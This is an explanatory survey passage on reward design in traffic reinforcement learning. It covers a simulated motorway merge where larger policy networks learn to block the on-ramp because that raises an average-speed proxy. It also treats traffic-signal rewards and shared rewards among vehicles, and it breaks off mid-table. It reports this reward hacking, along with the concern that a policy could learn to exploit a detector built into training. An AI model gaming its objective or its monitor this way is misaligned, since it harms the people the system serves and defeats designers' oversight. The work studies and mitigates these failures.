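Pan and colleagues built their merge with Flow and SUMO, using the Intelligent Driver Model to control the human-driven cars. The policy receives each robot vehicle's position and speed, along with those of the cars directly ahead and behind, and sets the vehicle's acceleration. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) later reused the merge in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, with 50 input numbers, ten accelerations and runs of 300 steps.

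Pan and colleagues trained each policy on a proxy reward and judged it by a true reward, which falls with longer commutes and stronger accelerations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the weights used in later work on this merge. The true reward weights commute time and acceleration at 1 each, and headway (the gap to the vehicle ahead) at 0.1. The proxy replaces commute time with average speed and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

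Pan and colleagues then varied the width and depth of the networks. Across their four simulators, which also cover pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, the number of adjustable weights varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. One of the small networks at the merge has a single layer of four units, or about 250 weights if it has 50 inputs and ten outputs. The later studies of this merge use four layers of 512 units, or about 800,000 weights.

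Small networks learned to merge and slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the robot vehicles on the ramp. As network size increased, the proxy reward rose and the true reward fell, with an abrupt drop in the true reward at a certain size. Pan and colleagues call this kind of abrupt change a phase transition because the behaviour changes qualitatively. Extrapolating from tests of the small networks would have given little warning of the drop.

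Pan and colleagues show the rewards in graphs, but Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) repeated the training with the large network and give figures in *Correlated Proxies*. Human-like driving received a true reward of about −2,280, while the policy trained on the speed reward received −57,380, 25 times worse.

It is less clear why the change is so sudden. One plausible explanation is that policies halfway between merging and blocking score poorly. If the robot vehicle creeps into the traffic at 5 metres per second and the others brake to 15, the average speed is only 14.5, compared with 22 for a proper merge and 23.8 for a blocked ramp. A learner that adjusts its behaviour gradually has to get past this low point, and a larger network may be more likely to do so. If so, blocking scores higher than merging at every network size, and the small networks merge only because they don't find the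 blocking policy.

The evidence for an exact threshold is limited. Pan and colleagues later classified 16 of the policies trained on the speed reward as acceptable and seven as problematic, leaving out unclear cases. They also note that a larger network doesn't always make a more capable agent.

### Four faulty rewards and three failures

The speed reward is one of four faulty rewards that Pan and colleagues tried in traffic. They distinguish three kinds of error. In misweighting, the proxy reward measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an ontological error, it captures the same idea with a different quantity, such as measuring congestion by speed instead of commute time. In an error of scope, it measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

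| Proxy reward | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No |
| Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes, abruptly |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes, abruptly |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |

The harmless case shows that an inaccurate reward doesn't always produce bad driving. A reward that gives too little weight to smoothness still discourages hard braking, since braking takes time. The lane-change penalty probably applies to a second road that Pan and colleagues simulated, a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. That simulation had one to four robot vehicles among 10 to 20 human drivers.

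Measuring speed only near the merge could make blocking even more attractive. If the robot vehicle stops further back on the ramp, outside the measured stretch, it no longer lowers the average speed. In the example with 20 cars, the score for blocking rises from 23.8 to 25. Pan and colleagues compare this to a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

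Traffic rewards seem unusually prone to sudden failures. Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards across all four simulators. Five led to a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. Three of those four were traffic rewards.

The researchers also tested whether finer control makes matters worse. Keeping the network size fixed, they rounded every acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. With a step of 1 metre per second squared, for example, the outputs 0.6 and 1.4 both become 1, while a step of 0.1 keeps them apart. As the steps became finer, the true reward fell but the proxy reward stayed roughly the same, whereas the proxy reward had risen with network size. A designer watching only the proxy would therefore not have noticed that the policies with finer control were worse for drivers.

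### Trying to detect the bad policies

In practice, a road operator may not be able to measure the true reward. Pan and colleagues therefore asked whether a program could recognise a bad policy by comparing it with a trusted one. The trusted policy is a fairly small network whose driving people have checked. The program runs the unknown policy five times and, every ten steps, compares the accelerations the two policies would choose in the same situation.

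One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The program takes either the mean of these distances over the run or their range. The table shows how often a randomly chosen problematic policy scored higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, where guessing would achieve 50%.

| Road and faulty reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean distance | Range of distances |
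|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured near the merge only | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 74.1% |

The mean distance was hardly better than guessing for the speed reward. Seven problematic and 16 acceptable policies make 112 pairs, and the program ranked 62 correctly. Using the range raised the number to 80. The mean may do badly because a policy that blocks the ramp can drive normally most of the time and differ sharply only when a vehicle should merge.

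The labels are a weakness of this test. One author assigned them by comparing each policy's true reward with that of other policies, so "problematic" is partly relative. This may be why most policies are labelled problematic under both misweighted rewards, although only one of those rewards led to misalignment in the main experiments.

Pan and colleagues suggest that designers could build such a detector into the training objective. The policy would then learn to score well on the detector too, so the detector would have to stay accurate even when the policy is trained to exploit its errors. A detector that ranks 55% or 71% of pairs correctly is far from reliable enough.

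### A proxy that stops working under pressure

Pan and colleagues checked whether speed and the other faulty rewards were poor proxies from the start. They took two versions of each policy, the one with the highest proxy reward and one from the first 1% of training, ran each 30 times, and calculated the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. For most of the faulty rewards, the correlation was strongly positive, and it stayed high after training even where the true reward had dropped. The speed reward at the merge was the only one with a negative correlation.

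Laidlaw and colleagues judged the same reward differently. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it matches their objective under the behaviour they have in mind, which for traffic is ordinary human driving. A 700-metre trip takes 25 seconds at 28 metres per second, 35 seconds at 20 and 50 seconds at 14, so higher speeds go with shorter trips. This relation no longer holds when the ramp is blocked. An average speed of 23.8 metres per second would normally mean trips of about 29 seconds, but in the opening example the average trip takes 41 seconds after five minutes.

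Their definition makes this precise. It starts from a base policy, which at the merge is a network trained to imitate the Intelligent Driver Model. Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy. R̃ counts as a correlated proxy if

r = E[ (R̃ − mean of R̃)/σ̃ × (R − mean of R)/σ ] > 0

where E is the average over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the two rewards. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

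This definition excludes rewards that nobody would call proxies for the objective, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, which would also produce terrible driving. It also sets a clear threshold for failure, since a designer whose trained policy does worse than the base policy could have used the base policy instead.

But whether average speed counts as a reasonable proxy under this definition depends heavily on the choice of base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between average speed and the true reward under human-like driving, since higher speeds went with shorter commutes. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation, but they compared totals for whole runs rather than single moments, and their vehicles were either fully trained on the speed reward or had barely begun to learn.

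### Penalising unfamiliar situations

If the proxy works in familiar situations and fails in unfamiliar ones, an obvious remedy is to penalise the policy for leaving the familiar ones. Human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so the penalty should apply to a policy that does, regardless of the average speed.

Laidlaw and colleagues measure familiarity by how much time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action, with later moments discounted. They call this distribution the occupancy measure, μ. The training objective becomes

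proxy reward − λ√χ², where χ² = Σ μ²/μ_base − 1

and the sum runs over all situations and actions. Suppose human-like drivers spend 0.1% of the time in situations where a vehicle stands on the ramp although it could merge. A policy that spends 1% of its time there has a √χ² of about 0.3, which is a mild penalty. A policy that spends half its time there has a √χ² of 15.8. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the more usual measure of how far two distributions differ, would be only 2.8 in the second case. The χ² penalty is therefore much harsher on behaviour that is very rare under the base policy.

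The coefficient λ should be σ̃√(1 − r²), so the penalty is stronger when the proxy is less reliable. With r = 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6, and the policy that blocks the ramp half the time would have to raise the proxy by more than 0.6 × 15.8 = 9.5 standard deviations to score higher than the base policy after the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that any policy that does score higher also earns more true reward than the base policy, provided it never enters a situation the base policy never enters. They don't prove that such a policy exists. The designer also has to know r, which requires some knowledge of the true reward.

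A second network estimates the penalty, since nobody can list all possible traffic situations. It learns to tell recordings of the current policy from recordings of the base policy. The more clearly it classifies a situation as typical of the current policy, the more the algorithm deducts from the reward.

The table shows the median true reward, in thousands, from five training runs at the merge, using the best coefficient for each kind of penalty. The penalties on actions compare only what the two policies would do in a given situation, not how often each policy gets into that situation.

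| Training | χ² | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Speed reward, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −1.33 |
| Speed reward, penalty on situations | −2.18 | −1.34 |
| Speed reward, penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −1.25 |

Without a penalty, the trained policy scored −57.38, compared with −2.28 for the human-like base policy and −0.93 for a policy trained directly on the true reward. The best penalty prevented the exploit and closed 84% of the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward. This suggests that training on a faulty reward can improve traffic considerably if the policy doesn't move too far from the base policy.

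The case for penalising situations as well as actions is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that small changes in a vehicle's actions can add up to a completely different situation, which a penalty on actions alone would miss. This made a large difference in their insulin simulator. But at the merge, the simpler penalty on actions closed 73% of the gap and did better than the χ² penalty on situations alone, which barely improved on the base policy. The KL penalty on situations had a good median but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one of the five runs must have gone badly wrong.

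The penalty's coefficient mattered more than its type. The next table compares two of the χ² penalties at different coefficients, with values again in thousands.

| λ | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −60.43 | −54.35 |
| 0.00002 | −62.01 | −1.35 |
| 0.00004 | −50.84 | −1.15 |
| 0.0001 | −1.29 | −1.38 |
| 0.0002 | −1.70 | −1.85 |

When the right coefficient is uncertain, a stronger penalty is the safer choice. If the coefficient is too large, the policy stays closer to human-like driving and loses part of the gain, but the exploit returns in full when it is too small. At 0.00002, the penalty on situations and actions worked in the median run, but the results varied so widely that some runs clearly failed.

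Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best coefficients by looking at the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy can't do. Their formula for the coefficient doesn't fully solve this problem, because the designer has to assume how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward. The proxy's standard deviation at the merge is 0.0002, so the best coefficient of 0.00004 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98. A designer who assumed a correlation of only 0.3 would set the coefficient to about 0.00019 and get a true reward near −1.85, which is still better than the base policy's.

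### Later tests on the same merge

Liu and colleagues start from the designer's uncertainty. They treat the true reward as unknown and train the policy against the worst reward that still has a correlation of r with the proxy. If R̃ is scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the guaranteed improvement in true reward, in standard deviations, is

r · E[R̃] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[R̃]²)

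where E[R̃] is the new policy's average proxy reward. With r = 0.8, an average of 1.5 and χ² = 4, the guarantee is 0.41. The formula from Laidlaw and colleagues gives 0.38 for the same policy, so the new guarantee is slightly stronger.

Their more important finding is that the network that estimates the penalty needed more training. In the original program, its training error at the merge stayed at its starting value of about 1.4, which is the error of a network that can't tell the two policies apart at all. When Liu and colleagues trained it for 200 passes over the data in every round, the error fell below 0.2. With this change alone, the older method produced policies that spent much less time in situations the base policy never entered.

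This makes it unclear what the penalty in the earlier traffic experiments measured. Laidlaw and colleagues had checked the estimate in the insulin simulator, where it was accurate. An error near 1.4 would also be correct if the penalty worked so well that the two policies drove almost alike. Still, the earlier merge results support the theory less strongly than they seemed to.

Liu and colleagues report that their policies have the best worst-case rewards and remain competitive on the true reward. However, the worst-case score excludes situations that the base policy never visited, because the reward there could be arbitrarily bad, and they report the share of such situations separately. A robot vehicle that parks on the ramp permanently may well be in one of these excluded situations, so the worst-case score alone can't rule out the exploit.

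They also tried a version in which the unknown reward must be a weighted sum of known quantities. This did especially well in traffic at the correlation used for training, 0.3, but less well when the true reward contained a quantity missing from the proxy. The merge is such a case, because no weighted sum of speed, acceleration and headway equals commute time.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add a correction to the speed reward. They object that a penalty keeps the learned policy close to the base policy. If the base policy drives poorly, a strong penalty preserves its faults and a weak one allows the exploit again. They learn the correction from comparisons between pairs of runs. In each round, they run the current policy and the base policy 19 times each and compare all 19 × 19 = 361 pairs.

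The learning rule is designed for an original reward that is mostly right. If that reward already ranks a pair of runs correctly, the rule keeps the correction small for both. If it ranks them wrongly, the rule tends to lower the reward of the worse run rather than raise that of the better one. At the merge, the correction therefore lowers the reward for standing on the ramp without raising it for everything the base policy does.

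The traffic results are the least conclusive of the four simulators. After two rounds, or 722 comparisons, the repaired reward did about as well as one learned from scratch. Traffic was also the only simulator in which the method never beat all the other methods by a statistically significant margin, based on three training runs. The comparison with penalties may also be unfair, because the best penalty coefficient for traffic was the largest one tried, and a larger one might have done better. In the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, a penalty had already closed most of the gap at this merge, so the objection to penalties is less pressing here than in the other simulators.

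A formula, rather than a person, chose the better run in these comparisons according to the true reward, with some random error. For a blocked ramp, a person watching two recordings would probably give the same answer. Later rounds compare policies that both merge, and people might find it much harder to tell which one leads to shorter commutes.

Rewards in some other merge simulations would make blocking less attractive. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) averages speed separately on the motorway and on the merging lane, and adds a term for the time vehicles spend below a minimum speed. If the two averages have equal weight, the one car on the ramp in the opening example counts as much as the 20 on the motorway combined, and blocking the ramp scores (25 + 0)/2 = 12.5, compared with 22 for merging. *Z-Merge* (2025) penalises queues on the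 motorway before the merge and in the acceleration lane. This covers vehicles that stop in the acceleration lane, but might not cover a vehicle that stops further back on the ramp.

### From one simulated merge to real ramps

The basic flaw doesn't depend on the simulator. Wherever a small stream of traffic slows a large one by merging into it, average speed can be higher with the small stream stopped. The failed policy on Cui and colleagues' long motorway also raised the average speed while far fewer vehicles got onto the road.

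The strength of the incentive to block a real ramp depends on the traffic. In the opening example, blocking increases the reward only while fewer than 12% of the vehicles are stuck. On a ramp that carries a fifth of the traffic, the queue would soon exceed that limit if the reward counted every vehicle in it. The simulated drivers behind the robot vehicle wait for as long as it stands there, whereas real drivers would try to get round it or call for help. The network size at which the behaviour changes is even less likely to apply to a real ramp, because it depends on the inputs, the training algorithm and the length of the runs.

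Holding vehicles on a ramp isn't always a mistake. At the on-ramp that Yan and colleagues simulated, holding back traffic upstream helped vehicles merge faster. An observer who saw a robot vehicle standing on a ramp for 20 seconds couldn't tell from this alone whether the policy was good. They would also need to know whether the vehicle eventually moved and how long the people behind it had to wait.

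The studies of remedies are not independent, because Liu and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues both built on the program and merge that Laidlaw and colleagues had used, with the same speed reward. Their results show that several methods can suppress one known exploit on one road. To find out whether the methods also work against unanticipated exploits, researchers would have to vary the ramp, the traffic and the faulty reward, and set the strength of the penalty before looking at the true reward.

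## Traffic signals, where speed rewards have often done well

Traffic signals trained on speed have often produced shorter waits than signals trained on other rewards. They have done so even though a signal could raise average speed in much the same way as the robot vehicle on the ramp, by keeping a quiet side road on red so that cars on the main road never have to stop. The evidence for signals is also cleaner than for robot vehicles, because several groups trained the same signal controller many times and changed only the reward.

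### Twelve rewards at one junction

In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) compared twelve rewards at a simulated four-arm junction in Greater Manchester. They calibrated the simulation with three and a half months of data from roadside sensors. The controller gives green to either the main road or the side roads. Once the minimum green time has passed, it decides every 0.6 seconds whether to extend the green or switch.

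For each reward, the team trained ten controllers, kept the best, and tested it in 100 runs at each of three levels of demand. The highest level slightly exceeded what the junction could serve. The table shows the average waiting time in seconds for most of the rewards and for two rules that don't use learning.

| Reward or rule | 1,714 vehicles an hour | 2,117 vehicles an hour | 2,400 vehicles an hour |
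|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed × estimated demand | 6.13 | 8.22 | 14.33 |
| Average speed | 6.24 | 8.61 | 14.95 |
| Queue length, squared | 6.35 | 8.56 | 16.22 |
| Queue length | 6.59 | 8.97 | 16.21 |
| Time lost | 6.79 | 9.23 | 15.84 |
| Waiting time | 6.64 | 11.88 | 26.27 |
| Change in time lost | 8.27 | 13.48 | 22.54 |
| Change in waiting time | 7.15 | 16.59 | 29.21 |
| Vehicles through the junction | 28.02 | 51.16 | 55.72 |
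| Rule: longest queue first | 6.32 | 9.51 | 21.33 |
| Rule: extend green while cars keep coming | 8.70 | 14.76 | 27.90 |

A reward of average speed multiplied by estimated demand gave the shortest waits at all three demand levels. At any one level, the multiplication doesn't change which policy is best, but it gives busy traffic more weight in training. In heavy traffic, waits were much shorter than with a reward that penalized waiting time itself.

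The lead over the queue rewards was much smaller, and at medium demand plain average speed did slightly worse than the squared queue. Because only the best of ten controllers was kept, the results show what a reward can achieve but not how reliably training achieves it. The published table also lists identical figures for queue length and for a demand-adjusted version of time lost, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.

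Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that the average-speed reward did well because it reflects cars creeping forward, which a queue count misses. But their time-lost reward also reflects creeping, and it did worse than average speed at every level. At any moment, traffic loses time at a rate equal to the number of cars times (1 − average speed / speed limit). The two rewards therefore use the same information, except that the speed reward averages over cars and the time-lost reward sums over them.

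The team's other suggestion fits the table better. They think measures taken at a single moment, such as speed and queue length, suit the learning method better than measures that accumulate between decisions, such as lost time and waiting time. They did not test either suggestion.

The departure reward did worst by far. A likely cause is that it counts vehicles per decision, and decisions here differ in length. If one car clears the junction every two seconds, extending the green by 0.6 seconds earns 0.3 points on average, while a switch, which includes the changeover and a new minimum green, might earn 3. The delay that weakened this reward in Colorado can't be the reason, since this version counts vehicles as they clear the junction.

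The algorithm discounts by 0.8 per decision, however long the decision lasts. Switching at every opportunity is therefore worth 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15, while extending forever is worth only 0.3 / (1 − 0.8) = 1.5. This reward favours constant switching, which wastes green time. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues don't describe how this controller behaved, so this explanation is a guess.

*LightSim* (2026), which introduces a simplified traffic simulator, also found that a departure reward was the worst at keeping queues short. On its queue score, where values closer to zero are better, the departure reward scored −41,435 and the queue-length reward scored −25,099. The best reward was pressure, the difference between traffic density before and after the junction, at −16,762. In both studies, then, the reward that matched the evaluation measure did worse on that measure than another reward. Demand in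 *LightSim* was below capacity, so throughput was nearly the same for all controllers, at about 3,540 vehicles an hour.

### A short travel time at a congested junction

*Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (Mundane, Manoharan and Singh, 2026) compares four rewards at a simulated junction with two signal phases, one for north–south traffic and one for east–west. The paper's own reward is the average of mass times speed across vehicles. In the main experiment every mass is 1, so the reward is average speed. The table shows averages over three repetitions, in runs of 1,000 seconds.

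| Reward or rule | Trips completed | Average queue (vehicles) | Waiting time | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 664 | 13.0 | 16.7 s | 41.9 s |
| Change in waiting time | 656 | 13.6 | 4.4 s | 47.8 s |
| Queue length | 654 | 13.6 | 9.3 s | 49.5 s |
| Waiting time | 381 | 79.8 | 320.1 s | 22.6 s |
| Rule: highest pressure first | 348 | 58.1 | 323.6 s | 26.5 s |
| Rule: longest queue first | 323 | 64.4 | 314.1 s | 35.7 s |

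Vehicles completed the most trips under the speed reward, which also gave the shortest queue and the lowest carbon dioxide emissions. They completed eight fewer trips under the reward based on the change in waiting time, a difference too small to mean much given standard deviations of 4 and 9. The speed reward came third on waiting time, although that was the measure on which it did best in Manchester.

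With the speed reward, an average of 13.0 queuing cars over 1,000 seconds amounts to 13,000 vehicle-seconds, or 19.6 seconds per completed trip. The same calculation gives 20.7 seconds for the reward based on the change in waiting time. If total standing time was about equal, the speed reward's higher waiting figure may mean that it left a few cars standing for much longer than the rest. Mundane and colleagues don't define that figure precisely enough to be sure.

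The waiting-time penalty completed only 381 trips, the fewest of the four rewards, yet had the shortest average travel time, at 22.6 seconds. This is possible if the average covers only finished trips, as SUMO's trip records do by default. The 381 trips took 381 × 22.6 = 8,600 vehicle-seconds in total, but an average queue of 79.8 cars over 1,000 seconds amounts to 79,800 vehicle-seconds. Cars missing from the travel-time average must therefore have spent at least 71,000 vehicle-seconds standing in the queue.

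The standing time alone comes to 120 seconds per car when divided among the 664 cars that the speed-trained signal got through in a run of the same length, nearly three times the 41.9 seconds that a whole trip took with the speed reward. By the same check, the travel times for the two rules without learning also leave out most of the delay. For the other three rewards, the finished trips account for about 28 to 32 cars on the road at a time, more than the number in the queue, so their travel times are at least plausible.

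Koohy, Stein and colleagues had warned of this bias in 2022 in *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*. They noted that a worse controller can appear to beat one that gets more traffic through. A controller that blocks one road completely and keeps the other clear can have an excellent average.

Something similar probably happened with the waiting-time penalty. If the signal kept one road green for most of the run, cars on that road would hardly stop and could finish in about 22 seconds. The queue averaged 79.8 cars in all three repetitions, which suggests it filled the available road.

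Mundane and colleagues list a maximum green time of 50 seconds, which should limit such behaviour. But their timings match the defaults of SUMO-RL, a library they cite, and according to SUMO-RL's *Sumo Environment*, the maximum has no effect unless the user turns it on. Even with the limit on, the signal could return to the favoured road after giving the other road the minimum green of 5 seconds. The other road would then have 5 seconds of green in each 59-second cycle, which includes two yellow phases.

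Mundane and colleagues also tried a reward that used real vehicle masses, from 200 kilograms for a motorcycle to 12,000 for a bus, so one moving bus counted as much as 60 motorcycles at the same speed. Vehicles completed 519 trips with this reward and 455 with the reward based on the change in waiting time, but the standard deviations were 108 and 61.

### The level of waiting and the change in waiting

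The level of waiting and its change seem to be very different rewards, since one led to a jam and the other to smooth traffic. Mathematically they are almost the same. Let w₀ be the total waiting time now, and w₁, w₂, w₃ the totals after the next decisions. A penalty on the level gives a discounted sum of

−(w₁ + γw₂ + γ²w₃ + …)

Rewarding the change gives

(w₀ − w₁) + γ(w₁ − w₂) + γ²(w₂ − w₃) + … = w₀ − (1 − γ)(w₁ + γw₂ + γ²w₃ + …)

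The controller can no longer influence w₀, and 1 − γ is a positive constant. If the run has no end and both rewards measure waiting in the same way, any policy that does better on one sum therefore also does better on the other. The same policy is best for both the level reward and the change reward, so the difference in results must come from how well the algorithm learns.

A traffic jam shows why the level of total waiting time is harder to learn from than the change in it. Suppose 80 cars have waited 300 seconds each, a total of 24,000. If the signal stays red for five more seconds, the total rises to 24,400. If it turns green and two cars leave in that time, the total falls to 78 × 305 = 23,790. The level reward is −24,400 for staying red and −23,790 for turning green, a difference of 2.5%. The change reward is −400 for staying red and +210 for turning green. With a discount factor of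 0.99, a neural network using the level reward also has to estimate sums of around −2.4 million, and small errors in these estimates can hide the benefit of turning green. The Colorado vehicles had less of this problem because their waiting term changed sign with the choice between Stop and Go.

Rewarding the change in a measure, rather than its level, is common. SUMO-RL's *Reward* describes it as the default, and Cabrejas Egea and colleagues list seven earlier studies that rewarded changes in delay. In Manchester, however, rewarding the change did worse than rewarding the level for both waiting time and time lost.

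The varying length of decisions may be the cause there as well. If ten cars stand still, they lose 100 vehicle-seconds during a ten-second switch but only 6 during the next 0.6-second extension. The reward for the change is then +94, although nothing has improved. The later terms of the sum cancel this out, but the reward is misleading until the network has learned that. The decisions in the 2026 comparison were all five seconds apart, so this problem didn't arise.

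### Mixed rewards and larger networks

Many designers combine several measures in one reward. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) examines the components of such a reward at a simulated junction in Kuwait. The full reward adds points for vehicles that get through and subtracts points for queues and waiting time. The signal phases follow a fixed order, and the controller only chooses how long each green lasts, between 15 and 60 seconds.

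With the full reward, the average delay was 27.8 seconds. It rose to 30.7 seconds without the waiting term and 32.7 without the queue term, so each term made up for much of the other's absence. With both removed, the reward counted only departures, and the delay rose to 76.6 seconds, compared with 49.1 under a fixed signal plan.

Alsaqabi concludes that without the two penalties the controller has no useful basis for choosing green times. A simple calculation suggests that the reward instead gave it a bad basis by favouring long greens. About 0.42 vehicles a second pass through the junction, so a 60-second green with its 3-second yellow earns 26 departures per decision on average, compared with 7.5 for a 15-second green.

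The highest-scoring policy is then to choose 60 seconds every time. The four phases would form a cycle of 252 seconds, with 192 seconds of red for each stream. A car that arrives at a random moment would wait 192² / (2 × 252) = 73 seconds on average, close to the measured 76.6. If the learned policy did this, a reward per second instead of per decision might have avoided much of the extra waiting.

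Pei, Borger and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control*, penalised queue length plus 0.2 times waiting time on a regular grid of 25 junctions, so a lane with five queuing cars and 60 seconds of waiting receives a penalty of 5 + 12 = 17 points, mostly for the wait. For an irregular network in Monaco, they left out the waiting term and penalised only queues. They argue that waiting times vary too much between roads of different length and capacity, which can make it harder for neighbouring signals to coordinate. They give this as a reason for the design, not as a result of comparing the two rewards in Monaco.

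Koohy and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in another real network, a group of signals in Ingolstadt, Germany. They found that rewards based on waiting time made traffic most predictable for neighbouring signals and so let more vehicles through. Their study is also the clearest evidence against speed rewards in signal control. With normal traffic, seven of the eleven rewards they tested gave shorter waits than MOVA, a commercial system common in Britain. The four that did not were two versions of average speed and two of pressure.

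They suspect that a signal's controller can't distinguish low average speeds caused by its own decisions from those caused by the signal upstream. They also expect the problem to be worse at quiet junctions. According to SUMO-RL's *Traffic Signal*, for example, the average speed is set to 1 when no vehicles are present. The first car to stop at an empty junction therefore lowers the reward from 1 to 0, while one stopped car among 20 lowers it by only 5%. The success of speed rewards at single junctions may not carry over to networks as a result.

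How rewards rank also depends on the city's goals. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained signals on their usual rewards in one simulator, then scored them in another on four objectives not used in their training, each emphasising efficiency, emissions, safety or fairness. On all ten networks and all four objectives, these signals scored lower than a controller trained directly on the objective. That controller also trained in the scoring simulator, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

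Only one of three remedies did better than leaving the signals as they were. It estimated the objective's hidden weights from test runs and then retrained the signals. The other two tried different weights and kept the best result, but did worse than no remedy. The successful method was partly protected from this because it could always return to the original policy. The benchmark didn't compare speed rewards with other rewards.

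One objective turned out to favour gridlock. It penalised queues and differences in how many vehicles each approach served. In gridlock, hardly any vehicles get through from any approach, so the differences are close to zero, and a gridlocked policy scored higher than one that was actually fair. Al Rafi and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting time. The fairness term in the later Colorado reward has a similar weakness.

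### Why signals and vehicles might differ

Speed rewards may work well at signals because cars waiting at a red light still count towards the average speed, as zeros. Suppose 20 cars on the main road drive at 13 metres per second, and a side road on permanent red receives one car every ten seconds. After two minutes, 12 cars are waiting on the side road and the average has fallen to 20 × 13 / 32 = 8.1 metres per second. A signal that alternates between the roads may well achieve a higher average.

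But the simulated merge also counted the robot vehicle on the ramp, and blocking still raised the reward because so few cars were stuck. A speed reward could likewise favour permanent red for a side road with one car every few minutes. The side roads in Manchester carry substantial traffic, so holding them on red would gain less reward. Once a queue reaches the edge of the simulated network, the average leaves out any further cars, as at the roundabout. None of these studies trained a signal on speed both with and without queued cars in the average, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

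Maximum green times are a weaker explanation. They force a signal to serve every road eventually, but the Manchester controller could extend a green indefinitely and the speed reward still did best. Forced service also failed to make up for a poor reward in the Kuwait experiment, where every stream got at least 15 seconds of green per cycle. Both tests are indirect. A direct test would train the same controller twice with a speed reward, once with a maximum green time and once without.

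A signal also has no position on the road, so unlike a vehicle it can't block the entrance to a roundabout or creep along to avoid a penalty. But a permanent red can block a side road in much the same way, so the more important difference between signals and vehicles may be how much control the policy has over which cars are counted in the reward.

A speed reward also worked well in an experiment on motorway diversions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning to Maximize Arterial Usage during Extreme Congestion*, Dutta, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained a controller to send cars off a congested motorway near Seattle through two exits. Training was stable when the reward was average speed, but unstable when it was the number of cars that stayed on the motorway. After a simulated accident, the speed-trained controller raised average speed by up to 21%.

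It did so partly by directing cars off the motorway. In ordinary congestion, it diverted the right-hand lane at the first exit 28% of the time, compared with 1% for the controller trained on the count. As training went on, speed kept rising while the number of cars staying on the motorway fell. A signal at a single junction can delay cars but can't divert them.

None of these studies trained both signals and robot vehicles on the same speed reward, at the same junction and with the same traffic, so they do not test the difference between the two.

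## Individual and shared rewards among many vehicles

When dozens of robot vehicles make the decisions at a junction, instead of a single traffic signal, the designer must also decide whose results count towards each vehicle's reward. If the reward covers only the vehicle's own trip, the vehicle can gain by entering the junction even when that leaves the others worse off. If every vehicle receives the same reward for the whole junction, their interests agree, but each vehicle can learn little from it about what its own decision contributed.

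### A game with two vehicles

Suppose two vehicles from conflicting streams reach a junction at the same moment, and each must choose Go or Yield without knowing the other's choice. If one goes and the other yields, the first travels at 10 metres per second and the second at 4. If both go, they block the junction and their speeds are 0. If both yield, they creep across at 2. They run the same policy and observe the same situation, so each chooses Go with the same probability p.

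With individual rewards, a vehicle can expect these speeds:

- Go: 10(1 − p)
- Yield: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

Go has a higher average reward than Yield while p is below 2/3, and a lower one above it, so training pushes p towards 2/3. At that point, both vehicles go in (2/3)² = 4/9 of their encounters, so they lock 44% of the time.

Now suppose both vehicles receive the average of the two speeds, which is 7 when one goes and the other yields. The expected rewards become:

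- Go: 7(1 − p)
- Yield: 7p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 5p

These are equal at p = 5/12, and the vehicles lock in (5/12)² = 17% of encounters. When the vehicles all use the same p, their average speed is 14p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² = 2 + 10p − 12p², which also peaks at p = 5/12.

Vehicles with individual rewards go too often because the harm to the other vehicle doesn't lower their own reward. A penalty can correct this. If each vehicle loses c points when both go, Go is worth 10(1 − p) − cp, which equals the value of Yield when p = 8/(12 + c). Setting p to 5/12 gives c = 7.2. A vehicle that chooses Go then has an expected penalty of 7.2 × 5/12 = 3. Its choice lowers the other vehicle's reward by the same amount on average, because the other loses 10 if it goes too and gains 2 if it yields.

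The right penalty depends on the speeds, so it changes with the traffic, and a designer can easily set it too high. With a penalty of 36, p falls to 1/6 and the vehicles rarely lock, but they both yield so often that the average speed is as low as with no penalty. Two altruistic vehicles, each rewarded only for the other's speed, also reach p = 1/6.

| What each vehicle maximises | Probability of Go | Both go | Both yield | Average speed |
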